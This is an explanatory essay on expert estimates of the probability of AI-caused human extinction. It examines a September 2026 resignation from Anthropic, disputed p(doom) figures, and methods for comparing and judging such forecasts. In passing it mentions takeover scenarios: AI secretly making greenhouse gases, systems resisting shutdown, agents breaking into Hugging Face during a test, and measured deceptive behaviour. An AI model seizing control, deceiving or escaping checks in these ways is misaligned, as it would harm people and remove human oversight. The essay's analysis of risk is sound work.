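# How far to trust expert estimates of the probability of human extinction

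## What an extinction probability is and why the figures are disputed

An extinction probability is a numerical estimate of how likely humanity is to die out, usually from a particular cause and before a particular date. Forecasters have produced such estimates for asteroid strikes, nuclear war and pandemics, but the ones now in dispute concern artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, executives and forecasters have publicly given figures ranging from well under 1% to above 95%, and there is no accepted way to tell which is most accurate. Some commentators conclude that the figures are worthless, while others think that even the lower ones would justify slowing the entire AI industry.

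### The episode of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in a thread on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining (the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text), mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and were "gambling with our lives". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the most widely shared line said that the people building the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. "Could" does not specify a probability, and the passages that circulated in the press gave no percentage.

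The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague who had stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, which is research into getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He replied on X that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He also said that current models pose no extinction threat, so his figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

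Coxon's warning drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Insiders had said similar things for years, and the columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, wonders whether this warning got more attention because of its timing. In July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

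On 9 September the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, about Hubinger's figure. He said that 10% seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", although "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* Newspapers published explainers, including the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Some reports gave a shorter period than Hubinger's decade or attributed his number to Coxon. By the weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a call to slow AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had told his staff that he was open to slowing down, according to the Greek site Insider.gr's version of a Bloomberg column.

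The objections came just as fast. Cantrill (2026), an engineer who builds computers, points out in *The contagion of fear* that Coxon has no expertise in bioweapons, critical infrastructure or extinction, and he asks for evidence as extraordinary as the claim. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to the percentage but not to warning people, because a lay reader who hears "10%" from a head of alignment science will assume that expertise and data stand behind it. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, made a similar objection to Hinton's numbers, saying that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it.

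Other critics questioned the motives behind the warnings. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wants rules too heavy for smaller rivals to bear. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer, reports this accusation along with the suspicion that the warnings are marketing. The marketing theory fits this case poorly. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* observes that the warnings prompted politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which would cost the companies revenue just as they prepare to sell shares to the public. The newsletter does grant that a person can make a good career out of speaking out. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to examine a figure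 more closely, but it cannot show that the figure is wrong.

Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks arguing about the number already concedes too much. In his view, the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and the public has come to accept that the technology's makers know best where it leads.

### The term p(doom) and the public figures

Insiders use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term comes from probability notation, in which p(A) is the probability of event A. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, citing a 2023 New York Times article, traces its first use to a Boston programmer in 2009 and says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, then popularized it. The New York Times article called p(doom) the "morbid new statistic" sweeping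 Silicon Valley. Shendruk (2026) quotes that phrase in *Stop trusting the extinction math* to reject the word "statistic".

Some people use "doom" to mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The wider category is usually called existential catastrophe, which means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. A person can consistently give a low probability of extinction and a much higher one of existential catastrophe.

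Widely circulated lists of p(doom) values tend to omit this detail. The table below includes it for five well-known people, in roughly ascending order. Yudkowsky's entry comes from *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the extinction argument, which he co-wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues.

| Person | Figure | What it refers to | Occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), with no deadline | Post on X, in the press September 2026 | Scribner |
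| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade | Post on X, September 2026 | Stanciuc |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction within the next few decades | *Guardian* interview, October 2026; same range on CNN, 12 August 2026 | 凤凰网; Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", with no deadline | Axios event, 2025 | Hindustan Times |
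| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No number: extinction is "the expected outcome" | If researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods | Joint essay, August 2025 | Bensinger and colleagues |

These entries are not directly comparable. LeCun ranks AI against another danger whose probability is unknown. Amodei's 25% could include disasters that most people survive, so it may imply a lower chance of extinction than Hubinger's figure does. Yudkowsky's statement is conditional and allows for the possibility that governments will stop the construction of superintelligence, as he wants them to, but Shendruk lists him at above 95% without stating a condition.

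Individuals also change their estimates. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### The ideas behind the numbers

Every figure in the table is a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes something will happen. For example, a traveller might be 90% sure that her sister will be waiting at the station. A measured frequency is the share of past cases in which something did happen, such as the share of flights that have crashed. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with an air passenger's odds, which are based on a century of safety records.

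A probability based on a hunch still has a definite meaning. If the traveller is 90% sure her sister will turn up, she should have no preference between winning a prize if her sister does and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from a bag in which nine out of ten balls are red. Her probabilities must also be consistent with each other. For example, she can't coherently give extinction a higher chance by 2036 than by 2100, because extinction by 2036 would also count as extinction by 2100. Gold accepts that technical people find such numbers useful for comparing beliefs and for revising them as news arrives. But the prize comparison doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize, and even perfectly consistent beliefs can be far from the truth.

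People often base a subjective probability on a reference class, a set of past cases they use to estimate how likely a new event is. An insurer pricing a policy for a new 19-year-old driver looks at how often other 19-year-olds crash. It could also look at drivers in the same town or owners of the same car, and each class would yield a different price. Estimates for AI depend almost entirely on which class is chosen. Optimists in the Los Angeles Times article point to nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug, doomsday scenarios that mostly failed to come true because people adjusted and fixed problems as they emerged. Hinton rejects the comparison because humans have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are.

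Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it rains on about thirty of them. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known results. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made experts' forecasts checkable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. Even if humanity survived, that would be only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The first gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99%, so if humanity is still here after ten years, the evidence favours the second estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

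A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of high accuracy on short-run questions. Superforecasters rate the risk from AI lower than specialists do. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 2.4%, according to Insider.gr. Neither figure is an extinction probability, since a catastrophe on that scale could leave most people alive.

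Probabilities are used to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning £50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50p. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, applies this rule to the whole human population, for which cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation.

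### Whether to believe a figure and whether to act

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two questions: whether a figure has enough behind it that a stranger should adopt it, and whether a different figure would change the decision at hand. Huang and Hinton, for example, talked past each other. Huang objected that the number rests on no research. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied in his *Guardian* interview that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of overturning. That argument addresses whether the risk should affect what people do, but it doesn't answer Huang's objection about the lack of research.

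The exact figure matters more to a decision when the precaution is more drastic. A household buys a smoke alarm without asking whether its yearly risk of fire is one in 200 or one in 2,000, but it would want to know before paying to rebuild the house in concrete. A person who distrusts every p(doom) can similarly support safety testing of new models with little hesitation, but needs a stronger justification for supporting a worldwide ban.

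Commentators disagree about whether the figures inform or mislead. The Bloomberg column in Insider.gr treats surveys of experts and tested forecasters as the best attempt yet at a question that nobody can answer with confidence. Gold and Shendruk, by contrast, argue that percentages make guesswork look authoritative. Shendruk cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who find no special knowledge behind the forecasts. Harford also doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI.

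The remaining position, shared by people who otherwise disagree, is that the figures are too rough to quote but high enough to act on. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk, yet he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because the stakes are so high. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but cautions against dismissing the fears. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares trading probabilities to a late-night dormitory argument, but calls extinction "a very real risk" and urges attention to nearer disasters, such as a rogue system seizing a regional power grid.

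However, calling the risk "high enough" is itself a claim about its size. Hinton told *Newsnight* that nobody can give a sensible estimate and, in the same interview, that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. The two statements are compatible, because someone can know that a risk exceeds a threshold without knowing exactly how large it is. But they still need grounds for saying that it does, and anyone who calls the risk of extinction completely unquantifiable has given up the most direct way of providing them.

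## Finding out what event, date and conditions a figure refers to

Two people who both say "10%" may disagree about almost everything, because each may be putting a number on a different thing. Anyone who wants to compare their figures, or act on them, needs to ask four questions:

- What is the event? It could be the death of every human, of most humans or of a tenth of them, or a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies.
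- By what date would it happen?
- In what sense would AI cause it?
- What does the speaker take for granted, such as that somebody builds powerful AI or that governments add no new safeguards?

Daniel Holz works on the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. When the podcast host Liron Shapira asked for his p(doom), Holz first asked whether "doom" meant human extinction or "just some really, really bad things", before he would give a number.

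### Event, date, cause and condition

The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* describes global catastrophic risk as a third category, besides extinction and existential catastrophe. The term has no precise definition, but it generally covers events that seriously damage human well-being worldwide, only some of which would lead to extinction.

Estimates can differ several-fold depending on which event they refer to. AISafety.info's *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2% and 0.4%.

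A figure also needs a deadline. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that over an unlimited period the probability of extinction is one, since humanity can't outlive the universe. He takes p(doom) to mean extinction fairly soon, say within a hundred years. That definition still covers both Evan Hubinger's ten years and the tournament's deadline of 2100.

Identical figures may refer to different events and dates. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom AISafety.info also cites, puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4%, the same as the median superforecaster's estimate. His date is earlier, which suggests that he is more worried than the superforecasters, but his estimate covers a wider event, which suggests that he is less worried. The matching figures therefore don't show that they agree.

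Scribner describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people either use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Someone who counts only loss of control will report a lower figure than someone with the same beliefs who counts both.

Conditions are easy to miss because speakers switch between conditional and unconditional estimates mid-conversation. Shapira, in *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, splits the argument into whether AI can kill everyone and, if it can, whether it will. His guest, a science educator, has a p(doom) of 70% by 2100, but gives a 95% chance that AI will kill everyone if it can. The two figures are consistent if he gives AI about a 74% chance of gaining the ability by 2100, because 0.74 × 0.95 is about 0.70. Quoting the 95% without its condition would make him sound far more certain of disaster than he is.

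### Several numbers from one person

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published separate answers to several versions of the p(doom) question, largely because people had misread figures he gave on a podcast. In his answers, "powerful AI" meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% for systems that humans build; 7% for later systems that AI builds |
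| Most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of an AI takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of someone building powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other routes, such as a permanent dystopia |

Christiano could have given an interviewer who asked for his p(doom) any figure from 11% to 46% without changing his mind. None of these is a probability of extinction. When he referred to most humans dying, he meant more than half, and he thought people might survive an AI takeover, mainly because the AI systems might care about humans a little.

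The 9% is an example of why the cause needs a separate question. It includes deaths from wars and terrorism during a period of very fast technological change that AI sets off. Christiano wouldn't describe these deaths as "from AI", but someone else might, and could then report 20% where he would report 11%.

Christiano's ten years start whenever someone builds powerful AI, so readers can't compare his 20% with Hubinger's figure without estimating when that will be. If powerful AI had an even chance of arriving by 2040, for example, its arrival by then would contribute 10 percentage points to the chance of mass death by 2050. Christiano also warned that his numbers changed from day to day, perhaps from 33% to 66%, and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

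Secondary accounts dropped much of this. AISafety.info lists Christiano's 20% among probabilities of extinction and explains only in a footnote that it refers to most humans dying. The same footnote gives 55% for a ruined future, but Christiano wrote 46%. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, accurately quotes him as giving something like a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The headline gives only the top of that range and replaces the event he described with "apocalypse".

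### How Hubinger's figure changed in retelling

Within days, reports had changed the deadline attached to Hubinger's figure. He wrote "within the next decade", which most naturally means by September 2036, but he was answering a thread in which Jacob Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", meaning about 2030. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's words correctly but a few lines later gives his deadline as 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) likewise described the researchers who spoke out, including Hubinger, as warning about "this decade".

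*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) credits Hubinger and gives the right period in the text, but its headline combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and date. The headline also omits the "more than" that made 10% a minimum. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributes Hubinger's ten-year period to Coxon. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* correctly notes that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's warning.

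Some news coverage also dropped qualifiers. Hubinger called the risk from present models "low", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* turned this into a statement that current models are not an extinction threat. TheWrap also quotes his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a broader event than Hubinger meant.

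Coxon's thread, which NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* quotes at length, gave no percentage to support Chen's headline of 10 September. But a day later he apparently gave one. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) paraphrases him as seeing a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check.

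L'Express attributes a figure of 10% within ten years to Coxon. That was his view if TMZ's paraphrase is accurate, but L'Express leaves out the condition he attached to the figure and presents it as part of the warning that caused the stir.

Coxon also attached different dates to different events. According to IBTimes Australia, he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027. He told WIRED that a catastrophic outcome could come in the next few years if alignment fails, and he told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now. These statements are consistent, since people could lose control of AI years before anyone died of it. A reader could still mistakenly combine them into a prediction of extinction by 2027.

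### Converting between dates

Figures with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly rates. Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call it r. Humanity survives one year with probability 1 − r, and n years in a row with probability (1 − r)^n. If p is the probability of extinction over the whole period, then (1 − r)^n = 1 − p, and so

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A 10% chance over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. The 3% from the 2022 tournament covers the 78 years to 2100, so its annual risk is about 0.04%. The first rate is about 27 times the second, although the original figures differ only by a factor of about three. Wrongly reading Hubinger's 10% as the chance by the start of 2030, little more than three years after he wrote, would give about 3% a year, three times the rate his own words imply.

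However, a constant yearly rate is a poor model of the risk from AI. TheWrap quotes Hubinger as saying he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On that view, the yearly risk stays low until such a system is close, then climbs steeply. It may later fall again, if Christiano is right to place almost all of the takeover risk within ten years of powerful AI. Extending Hubinger's 1.05% a year to 2100 would give a 54% chance of extinction, a figure he hasn't stated and may not believe.

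Helps told Shapira that his p(doom) by 2040 was only 5%. Together with his 70% by 2100, that implies a risk of roughly a third of a percent a year until 2040 and nearly 2% a year afterwards. Extending the first rate to 2100 would give a total of less than 25%.

A disagreement about timing can look like a disagreement about danger. Suppose two researchers both think that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived. One thinks there is a 50% chance that it will arrive early enough to do so by 2036, and the other thinks there is a 5% chance. Their estimates of the probability that it causes human extinction by 2036 would be 10% and 1%, although they agree about how dangerous the technology is.

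AISafety.info suggests that much of the superforecasters' low figure in 2022 is explained by when they expected powerful AI to arrive. They gave only a 3.75% chance that by 2070 AI would transform the economy, meaning growth of at least 15% in a single year. Yearly rates can show that two figures are far apart, but to find out why, we also need each person's probability that powerful AI arrives by a given date and their probability of extinction if it does.

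### Figures that already assume a response

Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans will take over allowed for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. When a reader asked about a world without those efforts, he put the chance at about 50%. A politician who judged 15% tolerable and cancelled the efforts would be relying on a number that no longer applied.

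A forecast that assumes a protective response can't show that the response is unnecessary. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will require strict testing of new AI models. She puts the risk of extinction at 1% with the testing and 20% without it, so her overall figure is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8%. A second forecaster thinks testing makes no difference and gives 4.8% either way. They publish the same number, even though the first believes that testing cuts the risk by 19 percentage points. A government deciding whether to require testing would need the figures with and without it.

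The opposite mistake is to read a conditional figure as an overall one. In TMZ's paraphrase, Coxon's 10% applies only if AI companies don't get things in check. If he thinks there is a fair chance that they will, his overall figure could be well below 10%. Hubinger stated no condition, so he may be more pessimistic than Coxon even though the press reported 10% for both.

Forecasts that assume no response are hard to make because it is unclear what "no response" would involve. Christiano doubted that anyone could coherently imagine a world with no effort at all, and found it hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation.

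The risk of extinction if governments happen to do nothing about AI can also differ from the risk if something prevented them from acting. Governments may do nothing because AI proved less dangerous than they feared, so the average risk in those cases might be modest. Removing protection while the danger is real could be far worse. A useful question would therefore specify the policy and how it changes, such as how likely extinction by 2050 would be if a government dropped a particular testing requirement next year and left its other policies alone.

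## Asking what evidence supports a figure

If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, nobody would start preparing without asking for evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to argue that a forecast isn't credible just because it includes a probability. People tend to trust any risk that comes with a number because most percentages they see, such as a chance of rain, come from a tested method. Narayanan and Kapoor think no such method exists for extinction by AI, and that governments shouldn't base policy on the figures. In a new preface to the autumn 2026 reissue, they wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous since 2024.

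### Frequency, theory and judgement

By their account, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways. She can point to how often similar events have happened, derive the probability from a theory they both accept, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Car insurers rely on frequency, and their choice of reference class might change an estimate by 20% or so, which is a difference they can tolerate. Political forecasters have to use less similar cases. When Greece seemed close to leaving the euro in 2015, no country had ever left it, but Philip Tetlock suggested comparing the situation with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is uniquely correct and that cases differ in degree. But they think extinction by AI is so unlike anything in the past that we can't estimate its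 probability from frequencies.

Theory can sometimes support an estimate for something that has never happened. Before the first atomic test, physicists wondered whether the blast might set the atmosphere on fire. They had no earlier tests to go by, but Hans Bethe calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible, as The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts. For AI, the nearest equivalents are predictions of when machines will match people. Several assume that an AI system would need about as much computation as a human brain, then make further assumptions about how much that is. Even if all these assumptions were right, we still wouldn't know whether people would lose control of such a system.

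The remaining kind of support is the forecaster's own judgement. She may have good reasons that she can't fully explain, and sometimes her record on similar questions is enough to justify trusting her. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can show skill at estimating the probability of extinction, partly because of how forecasts of rare events are scored. They also looked at the reasons that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave for their figures. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. They found no quantitative models behind such reasoning, and concluded that the forecasters' hunches were no more credible than anyone else's.

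A model wouldn't remove the need for judgement, because the model might be wrong. Suppose a model's estimate of the risk is one in a million, but its user thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the risk would be 5% if it were. Her overall estimate should then be about 0.01 × 5%, or 0.05%, which is 500 times the model's estimate. Almost all of that 0.05% comes from the 1% and the 5%, which are her own judgements.

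Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and they think companies may find them useful. They support forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on a particular test or effects on employment, because people can check these and learn who is good at making them. In 2024 they agreed with a 96% forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, but they thought this definition too weak for policymakers to learn much from the forecast.

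The new preface adds that forecasters don't intend to mislead anyone, and that quantifying forecasts is generally good. Narayanan himself advises a panel that forecasts AI progress. The pair don't expect safety advocates to stop giving percentages, but they want officials who hear one to know that no validated method produced it.

### The contrast with asteroids

Estimates of the extinction risk from asteroids are well supported. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. They can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics give an estimate of how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe by throwing up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide.

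Some invented figures show how the steps fit together. Suppose impacts that release at least one unit of energy happen once a year, and every tenfold increase in energy makes them five times rarer. An impact of at least a million units is six tenfold steps up, so it happens about once every 15,625 (5^6) years. If a million units is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next century is about 0.6%. An error in the relationship would change this estimate but would not make it useless. If each step made impacts six times rarer instead of five, the interval would be about 47,000 years, three times as long.

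Even a large dataset may not support extrapolation to extinction. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses terrorism to show this. Researchers compiled the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a regular pattern in how the number of attacks falls as the toll rises. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a chance of about three in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously. The pattern holds across a thousandfold range of death tolls, but extinction would mean a toll about ten million times beyond that range. If the number of attacks fell slightly faster at higher tolls, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

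The slope's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during those 50 years. Over seven tenfold steps, the difference between those two exponents changes the answer by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion. Past asteroid impacts are a much better guide to future ones, because they don't depend on people's weapons or aims, which can change.

Even the asteroid estimate rests partly on a guess about human behaviour. As titotal points out, we can reliably estimate how often an asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs will come our way, but not whether people would manage to deflect it. An estimate of extinction from AI depends almost entirely on human behaviour and on technology that doesn't exist yet.

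### What past cases can supply for AI

Forecasters have proposed several reference classes for AI, and each can answer a question that is only part of the one we care about.

| Reference class | What it can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Species extinctions | How often species die out, and from what causes | Whether AI will become a rival capable of displacing humans |
| Industrial revolutions | How quickly new technology can change work and wealth | Whether machines that replace human thinking would follow the same course |
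| Accidents that killed many people | How technical faults and human mistakes combine, and how large death tolls get | What happens if the system resists attempts to shut it down |

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of these as sources of a number, because none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative lessons. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help much either. titotal expects that there are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

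A formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice of class matters. If something has never happened on n occasions, the formula puts its chance of happening on the next one at 1/(n + 2). This assumes that the occasions are alike and that every possible rate was equally plausible before the first one. Someone who treats AI as the latest of 1,000 major inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, gets about 0.1%. Someone who counts only ten of them as comparably powerful gets about 8%. If no earlier invention is comparable, n is zero and the formula gives 50%. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would be around to record a case in which an invention killed everyone.

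Subjective probabilities have the same problem. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that anyone who gives a probability for a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is. A forecaster who thinks of extinction by AI as a new technology going wrong will have a different starting estimate from one who thinks of it as a species-level catastrophe.

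Researchers have some relevant evidence, so not every figure is a pure guess. For example, they can measure how often AI models behave deceptively in tests, or how often current safety techniques fail. Cosmos Institute compares these measurements with hospital admissions early in the COVID pandemic. Epidemiologists could use admissions to predict deaths, then check their models against actual deaths. But nobody has a tested model for estimating the probability of extinction from deceptive behaviour in a laboratory.

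Evidence can also narrow down the possible routes to extinction without giving an overall probability. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* discusses a 2025 study of several scenarios by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, although it accepted that such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. It considered extinction through climate manipulation plausible, because AI might secretly produce huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. This is a fair objection, and critics can raise it only because RAND set out the steps in its reasoning, which a bare estimate of "10%" would not show.

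### Defences of probabilities for one-off events

Some critics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and claim that probabilities make no sense for events that don't repeat. Scott Alexander answers them in the Astral Codex Ten essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite and largely agree with.

He begins by arguing that numbers express probability more precisely than words. Suppose a team of engineers concludes that a landing on Mars by 2050 is "very unlikely". The same phrase would describe a landing on Pluto or a trip to the Andromeda galaxy by then, though the three are obviously not equally unlikely. The team could invent more phrases to distinguish them, or it could give a number, such as 5% for Mars. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" could mean either.

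Alexander also denies that giving a percentage implies any particular amount of knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. The number describes how likely an outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. He thinks someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. People resist that answer, he says, because they do know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts is.

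The 50% rule can give inconsistent probabilities if we take it literally. Someone equally ignorant about whether AI, a pandemic or a nuclear war will end humanity can't give each a 50% chance, because only one of them can do so and the chances would add up to 150%. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a number, because someone still has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. Alexander's more modest claim still holds, since a person who has weighed what she knows can report the probability she reached.

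Alexander's best argument for taking such estimates seriously involves Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. If they give a president a 17% chance of impeachment, the figure is useful because the team is well calibrated. An oil trader would make better decisions with it than with a random number. If someone insists that it isn't really a probability, Alexander suggests calling it a "shmrobability" and using it the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

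That last step doesn't follow. The 17% is useful because the team has made many other forecasts, and outcomes have shown where those were wrong. Alexander's 20% may accurately report what he believes, but stating it as a percentage doesn't give it the same support. Cosmos Institute objects that people treat such figures as rough shorthand when challenged and as serious inputs when they want to calculate something. Alexander does say that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment.

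Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus when she answered Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people who avoid numbers are still making forecasts. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" has made one, but different listeners will interpret the word differently, and nobody can hold the speaker to it. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make such forecasts themselves. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much.

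Numbers also show how someone's opinion would respond to news. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise his estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise her estimate only to 10.2%, because she already expects it.

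The example works even better than Hickman intended, because the first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand chance that an attack would cause extinction, gives a one in 100,000 chance of extinction from this cause alone. That is ten times his original estimate of the total risk, so at least one of his figures must be wrong. Nobody could have caught the mistake if he had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead of giving numbers.

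Hickman's other example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers published confident articles predicting both outcomes. Russia invaded on 24 February. A changing number can summarise scattered news better than many articles can. But people could see within weeks whether these forecasters had been right to worry, while an extinction estimate can rise and fall for decades without any such check.

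### Unmeasurable uncertainty and ranges

Economists have argued for more than a century about putting numbers on unique events. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are spread across a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can form such a group because the case is "in a high degree unique". A fire insurer faces risk, since it knows roughly how many houses will burn but not which ones, while someone launching an entirely new kind of product faces uncertainty.

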